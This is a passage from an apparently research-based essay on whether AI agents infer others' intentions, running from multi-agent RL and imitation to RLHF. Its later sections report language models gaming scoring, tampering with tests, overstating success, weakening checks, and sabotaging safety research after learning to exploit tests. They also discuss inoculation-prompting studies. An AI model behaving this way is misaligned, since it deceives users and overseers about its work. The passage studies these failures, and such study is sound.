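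The standard method lists the other agents in the same order in each agent's input. An agent can therefore learn that the first one on the list takes landmark 1, and then ignore what that agent does. The researchers shuffled the order at the start of every episode, which made such fixed assumptions useless. With shuffling, agents succeeded about equally often with each other and with stubborn partners. Keeping several versions of every agent, so that each trained with a wider range of partners, improved teamwork among trained agents but did not solve the problem with stubborn ones.

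The probe results come from the shuffled agents and the failures in the table come from the unshuffled ones, so together they don't show that the agents knew their partners' intentions and failed to act on them. The failures do show that agents can learn to work together without reading intentions if habit is enough. The shuffled agents may have used the information in their first layer, but the researchers did not test this by altering it. Their partners were also other artificial agents, not human teachers, and none of them was trying to convey anything.

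### When it pays to know the partner

Shuffling gave the agents a reason to pay attention to each other. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) varied this incentive directly in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. The learner had a memory and could tell its partner at any moment whether to prepare ingredients or serve. Partners differed in how fast they did each job, and the learner's reward depended only on the soup.

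Linear probes could read a partner's speed from the learner's memory, even for partners it had not met in training. The probes' accuracy started at chance and rose as the learner gained experience with the partner. The learner also tended to give each partner the job that partner was faster at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, the learner reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered. Learners that could not direct their partners carried much less information about them, even less than learners trained with only one partner.

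The learner's decisions fit the information in its memory, which is better evidence that the learner uses that information than the landmark experiment provides. But a learner that keeps sending its partner to serve will have a memory full of serving, so the probe may partly be detecting the learner's own orders. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) addresses a similar problem by repeating its probes on random play, which removes the influence of an agent's own habits, and nearly all of its findings hold. Mon-Williams and colleagues could likewise give the partner random orders and then probe the learner's memory.

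The learner also didn't need to infer its partner's goal, because it had chosen the partner's job itself; it only needed to know how good the partner was. In another version, learners could perceive only their own square of the kitchen, yet those trained with varied partners still delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for learners trained with one partner. They could adapt to a partner they never saw, presumably from how their own work was going.

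Researchers can instead train a network to recognise intentions. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) point out that a single agent trained with many partners tends to learn a compromise strategy that works tolerably with all of them. They trained a separate network on labelled intentions, such as intending to pick up an onion, and used its output to choose among several specialist policies. This worked better in Overcooked than the single agent. The system's behaviour depends on the inferred intention by design, but the designers also supplied the list of intentions and the correct labels.

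Predicting a partner's next move is a weaker test. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses it to assess whether agents implicitly model their partners in the same game. In one example, the agent must predict that its partner will put an onion in the pot. But if the partner is already standing at the pot with an onion, the agent may be able to predict this without knowing what the partner wants.

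### Following an expert and remembering the route

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built agents that learn from a demonstration within a single episode. Kovač and colleagues cited an earlier version of these agents as an advance on their own. Players move through a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in a hidden, repeating order. A player gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong sphere. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in 12. An expert who knows the order is present for part of each episode, but the agent gets no direct reward for copying the expert.

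To measure what the agent learns from the expert, the researchers compare its scores when the expert stays throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), leaves halfway ($A_{\text{half}}$) or never appears ($A_{\text{solo}}$). They divide by the expert's own score, $E$:

$$CT = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 on its own. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets the route when the expert leaves scores 20 and then 10, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20 both times, which gives 1.

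In a simple world, the agents first learned to follow and then to remember. Eventually they learned to find the order by experimenting, so they no longer needed the expert and the measure fell back towards zero. The researchers prevented this by making the worlds harder as the agents improved. In the SocialAI School, agents that could work out each object on their own also stopped needing to watch the peer.

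The agents never learned the task unless they were also trained to predict the expert's position. In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) had argued that artificial agents would need some built-in sensitivity to others, like newborns' preference for faces. The result supports their argument, at least for this task.

The trained agents could follow and remember a route recorded by a person, although the only person who recorded routes was a member of the research team. The researchers also used a test from animal research with two equally good solutions, which here were the two directions around the spheres. The expert went one way in some episodes and the opposite way in others. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the expert's direction. The agent must have got the direction from the expert,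 because both directions earned the same reward.

The agent also copied an expert that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and it kept following that order after the expert left, even though it lost points for the mistakes. The researchers attribute this to training with experts that were nearly always right. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent could still work out the correct route when up to 30% noise disturbed the expert's movements, although it had never trained with such an expert. The agent can evidently learn from an expert that moves erratically, but it doesn't seem to detect when the expert is failing at the task.

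Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may remember either a path across the landscape or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves, which would make the old path useless. Even an agent that passed this test would only have shown that it remembered a sequence of places to visit. They leave open whether this kind of training could lead to a theory of mind.

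### The social neuron and the goal neuron

Bhoopchand and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect, from the 512 units of the agent's memory, whether the expert was present. The classifier relied on very few units, and the activity of these "social neurons" changes sharply when the expert appears or leaves. The researchers write that such a neuron "encapsulates the notion of agency". That is too strong, because a neuron can register the expert's presence, as a motion sensor would, without representing the expert as someone who acts for reasons.

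Another unit, the "goal neuron", is active while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the expert is present, and even when the agent re-enters a sphere and earns no reward. Its activity therefore reflects the agent's own visits to possible goals, and there is no sign that it reflects where the expert wants to go.

The researchers describe two tests on the social neurons as causal interventions. In one, they replaced these neurons' recorded activity with random values, and in the other they replaced the activity of all the other neurons. They then measured how well the classifier could still detect the expert. The tests show which neurons contain the information, but not whether the agent uses it, because the agent was not acting on the altered values. The researchers could have tested this by altering the social neurons while the agent was moving. If it stopped following an expert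 in plain view and continued from memory, that would show that the neurons help it decide when to follow.

### Subgoals that nobody labelled

The representations that come closest to a demonstrator's goals appeared in networks that learned by imitation. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded artificial experts in a grid world and a simulated four-legged robot. The experts had to visit certain coloured places in order and ignore the others. The researchers then trained sequence models, the kind of network that underlies language models, on the recordings, which contained no rewards or goals:

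$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[-\ln p_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \ln p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t})\Big]$$

The first term is behavioural cloning, since it rewards the network for predicting the expert's next action $a_t$ from the observations so far, $o_{1:t}$. The second rewards it for predicting what the expert will observe next, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

In the grid world, a linear probe could identify which subgoal the expert was pursuing, and its confidence rose as the expert moved towards that subgoal. The formula has no term for subgoals, so the network presumably learned to infer them because doing so helps with prediction.

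Kobayashi and colleagues then tried to control the network. They took the activity $e$ partway through it and added a small adjustment, with a different matrix $U^{(g)}$ for each subgoal $g$:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

When the adjustments were switched on in the right order, the network usually completed series of subgoals that were longer than those in training and in new orders. The adjustments worked best in the middle layers, although the probe could detect the subgoal from there through the last layer. By the last layers, the network may already have converted the subgoal into a particular movement, so changing the subgoal there would be too late to affect that movement.

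This shows that the network contains reusable routines for reaching each place. It is weaker evidence that the network's estimate of the subgoal triggers them, because the researchers used labelled examples to train each adjustment to produce the right behaviour. A second network, however, learned to generate adjustments without labels, and switched between them almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals. This worked only if the researchers first finished training the original model to predict the experts and then left it unchanged.

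The model predicts actions from the expert's own observations, as if it were the expert. A robot watching a teacher across a kitchen would have to infer the teacher's subgoal from a different viewpoint and keep that subgoal separate from its own.

### From readable to used

A network can contain information that has no effect on its behaviour. Some of Labash and colleagues' food-seeking agents, for example, carried information about what the dominant animal saw but did not act on it.

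Probing also can't distinguish a network that acts on a fact from one that acts on something that usually accompanies it. An intervention can help because it changes the representation without changing the outside world. If the agent's behaviour changes to match the new content, the representation probably helps produce that behaviour.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test whether a trained agent forms plans. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the level impossible. For every square of the board, linear probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and also where it would push boxes. The probes predicted these moves far better from the agent's internal activity than from the board alone, which suggests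 that the agent had formed a plan.

The researchers then made the agent change its plan. Each probe had learned a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "from the left" or "never", and they added this vector to the activity $g_{x,y}$ for a particular square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for a direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent completed the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In levels where the aim was to send a box along the long route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The random vectors served as a control, since almost any disturbance might divert an agent from its usual route. The other vectors came from probes that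 had only learned to read the plan, so the experiment links the information the probes read to what the agent does.

However, this was the agent's own plan. To run the same experiment on the landmark agents, researchers could add the vector for "agent B is going to landmark 3" to agent A's first layer. If A gave up landmark 3 while B stayed where it was, A would be acting on its estimate of B's destination.

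A small effect would be harder to interpret. Doering and colleagues edited their network's estimate of a pedestrian's beliefs to mark the destination as closed. The prediction for that destination fell by only about 0.02 after a quarter of the path, and by less after half of it, when the path already reveals a good deal about where the pedestrian is going. The network may use the edited belief when it has little other evidence, so researchers should make such edits early in the path.

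Researchers can also look for clues in an agent's mistakes, which requires no editing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extracts a language model's internal map of a grid and judges the model's moves against that map, because an agent can act sensibly on a wrong map and still miss its goal. In the landmark task, researchers could select the episodes in which the probe gives the wrong destination for B. If A avoids that landmark and bumps into B at the real one, its mistake would be consistent with the information in its network.

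### Copying an expert without inferring a goal

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* that a learner can come to value the same things as its teacher, and have much the same map of the world, by simple copying. These similarities alone therefore don't show that the learner worked out what the teacher wanted.

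Each simulated learner searches a ten-by-ten grid with walls. Four squares hold average rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75 points, and the learner loses a point for each move that earns nothing. For the first ten episodes, the learner shares the grid with an expert that has practised there for 120 episodes. The learner then searches alone for ten episodes.

Some learners use a rule called decision biasing, which mixes the learner's own policy with a tendency to approach the expert:

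$$\pi_{DB} = (1-\omega)\,\pi_{\text{own}} + \omega\,\pi_{\text{social}}$$

The social part always picks the step that brings the learner closest to where it last saw the expert. If $\omega$ is 0.5 and the learner would otherwise choose each of the four directions with equal probability, it takes that step with probability 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5, or 0.625.

Others use value shaping. When the expert takes an action in some square, the learner adds a bonus $\kappa$ to its own value for taking that action there:

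$$Q(s_{\text{expert}}, a_{\text{expert}}) \leftarrow Q(s_{\text{expert}}, a_{\text{expert}}) + \kappa$$

All values start at 1. If $\kappa$ is 2 and the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta$ set to 1, seeing the expert turn left once raises the learner's probability of turning left there from 0.25 to 0.71. Neither rule uses information about where the expert is going or why.

The researchers gave each rule to two kinds of learner. A model-free learner updates its values only from what actually happens to it. A model-based learner also builds a map of which moves lead where and uses it to simulate moves. Two more learners, one of each kind, never saw the expert.

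In the first experiment, the expert left partway through and nothing else changed. While it was present, all four social learners did better than the solitary learners, and the value shapers matched the expert. After it left, three of the four continued to do well, and the model-based learner with decision biasing ended up ahead of both value shapers. The three that did well alone also had values closer to the expert's than the solitary learners' values were, especially near the rewards. The maps of the two model-based social learners were also closer to the expert's.

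The second experiment swapped two of the rewards when the expert left. Value shapers did worse at first because their bonuses now led them to the wrong places, but the model-based learners recovered. In the third experiment, the learners started from new squares. Some of the social learners briefly did worse, but the model-based ones still outperformed the model-based learner that had trained alone.

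The model-free learner with decision biasing was the exception in all three experiments. Its performance collapsed as soon as the expert left, and in the first experiment it fell below that of a model-free learner that had never had help. It had mostly experienced the squares along the expert's routes and had no map for planning a way back from anywhere else. The model-based learner followed the same copying rule but could replan.

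The other learners came to resemble the expert because copying took them to useful places, where they learned from their own rewards and built their own maps. Keßler and colleagues did not include a learner that inferred the expert's goals, so they can't say how much better it would have done. They also never moved the walls, and their expert was not trying to teach. Still, the simulations show that a learner can share an expert's values and adapt to changes without inferring anything about the expert, so these abilities alone don't show that a learner understands the expert's goals.

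### Separating inference from convergence

In these simulations, whatever is good for the expert is also good for the learner, so the two would tend to end up with similar values anyway. A better test would give them different rewards. Suppose the expert collects blue tokens that are worth nothing to the learner. A value shaper would go after blue tokens until experience removed the bonus, because it has only one set of values and can't separately record what the expert wants. A learner that had inferred the expert's goal could leave the tokens alone, and still fetch one if it later earned a reward for helping.

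Researchers could also test a learner with an expert that fails. They could put a locked gate in front of the best reward, so that the expert walks up to the gate and has to stop, then remove the expert and open an entrance on the far side. A value shaper would have bonuses only for the moves that led to the gate, while a learner that had inferred the destination would look for another way in. The learner must not have found the reward beforehand, or its own memory could explain the search. This test is similar to the dropped cup case, and it requires changing the walls, which Keßler and colleagues left for future work.

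Bhoopchand and colleagues' two-direction test rules out that the agent and expert found the same solution independently. But an agent can pass the test by copying the expert's route, so the test can't show that the agent inferred a goal.

Even a successful intervention could leave doubt about what the agent represents. In the landmark task, an agent should respond the same way to "agent B is going to landmark 3" and "landmark 3 is taken", so one that gave up landmark 3 after an edit might represent only the second. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could train the agents on two versions of the game, one that rewards spreading out and one that rewards meeting, with a signal to show which version they are playing. If the agent represents B's destination, the same edit should send it away from landmark 3 in the first version and towards it in the second.

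## Agents trained on human approval, from simulated robots to language models

The landmark agents learned from rewards that programmers had written. A person can also provide the reward directly, by praising or scolding an agent while it works. Standard RL treats praise as a number to maximise, but people who praise a learner usually expect it to work out what they mean.

### What people mean by a reward

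In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Participants used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback. The robot's learning program ignored the clicks and applied every reward to the situation as a whole.

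Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had not achieved anything with the object, so they presumably meant something like "use that next". Many said in interviews that they had tried to guide the robot this way. The program could not interpret the reward as guidance, because standard RL treats a reward as feedback on what has already happened.

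On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Several said they thought it would learn better from encouragement. But rewarding an RL program after a mistake makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. The participants also adapted to the robot. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed it made no difference, and they gave rewards more often as training went on. All but one taught the task successfully, so a learner can benefit from a teacher even when it misses part of what she is trying to convey.

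### Praise that leads nowhere

In other tasks, the misunderstanding can stop the agent from learning the task at all. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs in a garden laid out as a three-by-three grid. The dog had to get from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were flowerbeds. The feedback ranged from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

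Suppose an owner praises her dog for each correct step, scolds it for stepping into the flowerbeds, praises it for coming out, and gives it treats when it enters the house. The dog is now halfway up the left side. It could go up, right and right again into the house, or it could walk in a circle.

| Step in the circle | Feedback | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the corner | Praise | 0.5 |
| Right along the path | Praise | 0.5 |
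| Down into a flowerbed | Scolding | −0.5 |
| Left, back onto the path | Praise | 0.5 |

Each lap earns a net reward of 1 and brings the dog back to where it started. With a discount rate of 0.9, the two options are worth

$$V_{\text{circle}} = \frac{0.5 + 0.9(0.5) - 0.9^2(0.5) + 0.9^3(0.5)}{1 - 0.9^4} \approx 2.64$$

$$V_{\text{house}} = 0.5 + 0.9(0.5) + 0.9^2(1) = 1.76$$

A dog that maximises reward will therefore keep circling and never go home. If the owner used a shock instead of a scolding, circling would be worth only about 1.47, and this dog would go home. A more patient dog, with a discount rate of 0.99, would still circle.

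A dog that treated the feedback as a message would have no such problem. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe a learner that uses Bayes' rule to infer which policy, $\pi^*$, the teacher has in mind:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the lesson, and $f_i$ is the feedback the teacher gave when the learner took action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Praise for an action makes policies that include it more probable, and scolding makes them less probable. The learner has no reason to make a second lap, because it would only confirm what the learner already believed.

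Most people teach as if they had this second kind of learner. In the 2015 experiment, participants judged single moves by different dogs, and the researchers added up the feedback for the moves in a six-step circle. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Seventeen of them praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 approved of any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn endless praise by walking back and forth.

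In the 2019 study, 540 people trained working learning programs. Some of these maximised reward, while others treated feedback as a message and inferred the target policy from it. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much better at teaching the whole task to the learners that inferred the policy. They didn't praise the reward maximisers any less for the steps those learners were exploiting, even when they saw the dog going in circles. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy instead of a dog. Simulated teachers who saved their rewards for the house taught every type of learner, so the reward maximisers were teachable.

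People do gradually withdraw praise from a learner that performs well. In another experiment, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days in a row, and by then the total for the six-step circle was no longer significantly above zero. But people still praised the individual steps. They seem to have a strong habit of using praise to communicate, whatever they believe about the dog.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that this habit makes sense when the learner is a person. They imagine a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After graduation, the mentor stops reading his work, but the student keeps writing this way because he has learned to value clear writing. If he had wanted only praise, he would have had no reason to continue.

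Teachers may also overestimate how much a machine has understood. In *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), people watched RL agents learn and described what was happening. They readily credited the agents with goals, knowledge and strategies. Some thought an agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function didn't include safety.

### Training language models on approval

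Developers now train language models on human approval at a much larger scale. A model first learns to predict text, then usually learns to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds three steps.

First, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Second, the developers train a separate network, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

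$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, with answers in place of actions. Third, the language model writes new answers, and RL adjusts it to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model as it was before this step, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it.

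RLHF combines two ways of learning from human approval. The reward model treats a person's choice as evidence of what she values, but the language model then maximises the resulting score. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model will give agreement a high score and the language model will learn to flatter. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), describes a similar failure in a simulated robot. A claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which fooled the human observer.

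For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the human judge with an automatic check. The model writes several solutions, a program tests each one, and RL makes the model more likely to produce the solutions that passed. An incorrect solution that passes the test earns the same reward as a correct one. In an assistance game, the machine would treat a passed test only as evidence of what the person wants.

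### Theory-of-mind tests and altered stories

A language model may learn a great deal about people's intentions without being rewarded for working them out, because the text it learns to predict is full of them. Researchers have tested language models for theory of mind using stories about mistaken beliefs. In one story, a person finds a closed bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". To predict that she will expect chocolate, a reader has to keep her belief separate from the facts.

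In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve many of these problems. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, responded by making small changes to the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but the model he tested still predicted that she would expect chocolate. It had apparently matched the story to a familiar kind and given the usual answer.

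Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a good average score, because a reader who understood the story would not be confused by a transparent bag. This is a reasonable demand, and the SocialAI School made the same one of GPT-4 when it changed the objects in the examples. But an altered story can also test something other than theory of mind. To pass this one, a model has to know that people can see through transparent plastic and notice that the detail matters. The models in that exchange are also several generations old. A current model could well solve both versions, but it may have learned the answers from its training data, since both sets of stories have been public for years.

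A model can also correctly identify what someone believes without using that information. *SimpleToM*, a 2024 benchmark, includes a story about a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside. Models usually answered correctly that she didn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the crisps. GPT-4o's performance on Gelpí and colleagues' lunch problem also varied with how they asked the question. A model's answer to one question about a person is therefore a poor guide to how it will reason about that person elsewhere.

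### Exploiting the score against the user's wishes

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In a well-known early example, a program steering a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. The program had no general knowledge of races or of what people wanted from them, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong.

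*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, argues that a failure to understand what users want no longer explains why language models cheat on tasks. METR gave programming tasks to o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. In some runs, o3 tampered with the scoring instead of doing the work. It did so in only 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. After o3 had produced a plan to tamper with the scoring, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

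They also tried to prevent the behaviour on one task by adding a sentence or two to the instructions. The table, which Rogero reproduces from METR, gives the percentage of 20 runs in which o3 planned an exploit.

| Added instruction | Runs with a planned exploit (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95 |
| Do not cheat | 80 |
| Do not reward hack | 70 |
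| The code will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70 |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so none of these instructions clearly helped. o3 may have already known what the user wanted, but that knowledge may have had little influence on its plan. Alternatively, o3 may not have classified its plan as cheating. METR found some support for this second explanation, since o3 reliably answered on some other tasks that its exploits did fit the user's intention. METR also suggests that a model may treat an evaluation as a game in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge.

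People in the same position behave differently. METR paid human testers more for higher scores on its tasks, but knows of only one who exploited the scoring in a similar way. It notes that testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them.

Reports from 2026 show that the problem has continued, though not in every model. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the test in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. The research group Transluce found related behaviour in ordinary coding sessions, where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports exploit rates from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore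 be very capable without exploiting these tests.

Some of the new studies look for evidence that the exploits are deliberate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) puts loopholes into games and examines the reasoning that models write before they act. In some cases, the model restates the rules, dismisses the legitimate options and then breaks the rules. A model that has used a loophole once almost always uses it again, which the study treats as a second sign of intent. This repetition is much weaker evidence than the reasoning, because a model that misunderstood the rules would also keep making the same mistake.

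Models do not always openly acknowledge an exploit in their reasoning. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes with an exploit, and suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Developers can also make this evidence less reliable by penalising a model for writing about cheating. The model may then learn to cheat without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention would not show that it was unaware of what the user wanted.

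A model can also know about an exploit without using it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures what a model can explain about its evaluator separately from whether it exploits that evaluator. Training on instructions and human feedback seems to strengthen the model's knowledge of the evaluator, while safety training partly suppresses the exploits. A well-behaved model may therefore know as much about an exploit as a model that uses it.

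### The user or the grader

In most training tasks, we can't tell whether a model is trying to please the grader or do what the user wants, because the same answer achieves both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these aims by training o3 on synthetic documents that changed its beliefs about what the grader rewards so that they conflicted with what people wanted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its RL training progressed.

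o3's behaviour followed the change, as the Sokoban agent's did when its plan was edited, which suggests that o3 used its representation of the grader's preferences. An agent that can work out a grader's preferences is already modelling something like another party's goal, though in this case training had given more influence to the grader, which was the wrong party.

### Changing the stated purpose of training

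If a model takes the user's wishes into account at all, it should matter during training whether the user asked for an exploit. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), some of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model on programming answers that exploited the one visible test, passing it but failing on other inputs. In some training runs, the request included an instruction to write code that would work only on that test. The training answers were the same, but the model later responded to normal requests with more correct solutions and fewer exploits than a model trained without the instruction. Two of the four instructions left the model better at the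 task than before training, although every training answer was an exploit. Instructions unrelated to exploits worked much worse.

The natural explanation is that the instruction changes what kind of assistant the model learns to be. Writing code that only passes the test is obedient if the user asked for that, but if she asked for working code, the model is learning to go against her wishes. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. When the training prompts said "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned the narrow behaviour, but the wider misalignment almost disappeared.

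Those experiments used imitation, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the method to RL, using programming tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to exploit the tests went on to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals in other settings. When told that exploiting the tests was acceptable, models still learned to do it but did not become broadly misaligned. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the instructions.

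Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this result in *Shallow Beliefs*, using a different model and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. With an instruction such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that exploited the tests were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned to exploit them. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so the benefit may depend on the model or the training setup.

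Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea before RL, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this opinion when challenged and approved of its own exploits. But once it learned to exploit the tests during RL, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them.

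The documents did work when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions that the model did not already associate with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can create a new association but does not easily override an old one. The model could state and defend a belief that didn't control what it learned next. This is a reason for caution about o3's ten answers of "no", which are also statements about a behaviour rather than evidence of what produced it. It is less of a problem for Højmark and colleagues, who also used synthetic documents but measured their effect on the model's behaviour.

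### Does the model understand the instruction?

Part of the effect of inoculation prompting seems not to depend on the meaning of the instruction, which makes the technique weaker evidence that models take account of intentions. A model may just learn that certain words go with certain behaviour, much as a SocialAI agent could learn that a peer's arm to the left goes with the left box.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time when the training instruction was present and almost never after the researchers removed it. The method is meant to produce this result, but the result would be the same whether the models understood the instruction or had only learned to respond to it as a cue.

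Africa and Holmes (*Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, 2026) tested what happens when a user types the training instruction back in. With one version of the method, 12% to 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. They also cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that a sentence similar in form to the instruction can bring the misalignment back even if it means the opposite. A person who had acted badly because she was asked to would not do it again on hearing a similar sentence that asked her not to.

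To keep users from typing the trigger, Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token, a unit of text that the model can process but nobody can type. They first trained the token on about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers so that it stood for the bad behaviour. Misaligned answers then fell to 8% or less when a user typed the original English instruction. The method failed for flattery and harassment, and where it worked, it hid the bad behaviour rather than removing it. Anthropic has used ordinary inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

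The wording of an instruction can matter in ways that are hard to explain by its meaning. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations that praised users for correct answers to arithmetic problems, which also taught it to agree with wrong ones. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Results in RL are also uneven. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with inoculation prompting still exploited programming tests in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the prompt it received afterwards.

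Still, meaning must matter somewhat, because unrelated instructions work much less well than relevant ones. The model evidently distinguishes exploits the user requested from those she didn't, and this affects what it learns. But what it learns can then depend on how a sentence is phrased, which is an unreliable guide to what the user actually wants.

### Knowledge without motivation, or words without a user?

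One interpretation of the reward hacking results is that a model like o3 works out what the user wants but isn't motivated to do it. Similarly, a student who copies an answer knows that the teacher wanted her to solve the problem. RL on automatic checks could easily produce this gap between understanding and motivation, since the check rewards an exploit even if the model understands that nobody wanted it. The reasoning that models write before an exploit fits this interpretation well, particularly when they restate the rules first.

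On the second interpretation, the model can describe well what users want when someone asks, but does not use a stable representation of this particular user as it works. Asking whether a plan fits the user's intention may itself suggest that something is wrong, and a model trained on human approval will have learned what people like to hear about cheating. The model that defended reward hacking in conversation and then generalised in the opposite direction shows that what a model says can be very different from what guides its behaviour.

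The first interpretation seems right for at least some of METR's cases. If o3 had only been giving the answer people like to hear, it should have condemned its exploits on every task, but it reliably defended them on some. Its answers varied with the task, as real judgements about the user's wishes would. Some of those judgements may still have been wrong. On the tasks where o3 defended its exploits, it may have misunderstood the user or found an excuse. Both interpretations could be true of the same model on different tasks.

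METR's added instructions can't show whether the model knows what the user wants, because the user wanted honest work in every version. A better test would keep the task, the loophole and the score the same but change what the user wants. One user could need working software, while another could want the model to find and exploit flaws in the test. Researchers would ask the model what the user wants, wording the question in several ways, before and after it acted. If its answers always matched the user's purpose but it exploited the test for both users, it would know what each of them wanted and not act on it. If its answers changed with the wording of the question, there would be little reason to think it had a stable idea of what the user wanted.

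## What explicit understanding of intentions would require

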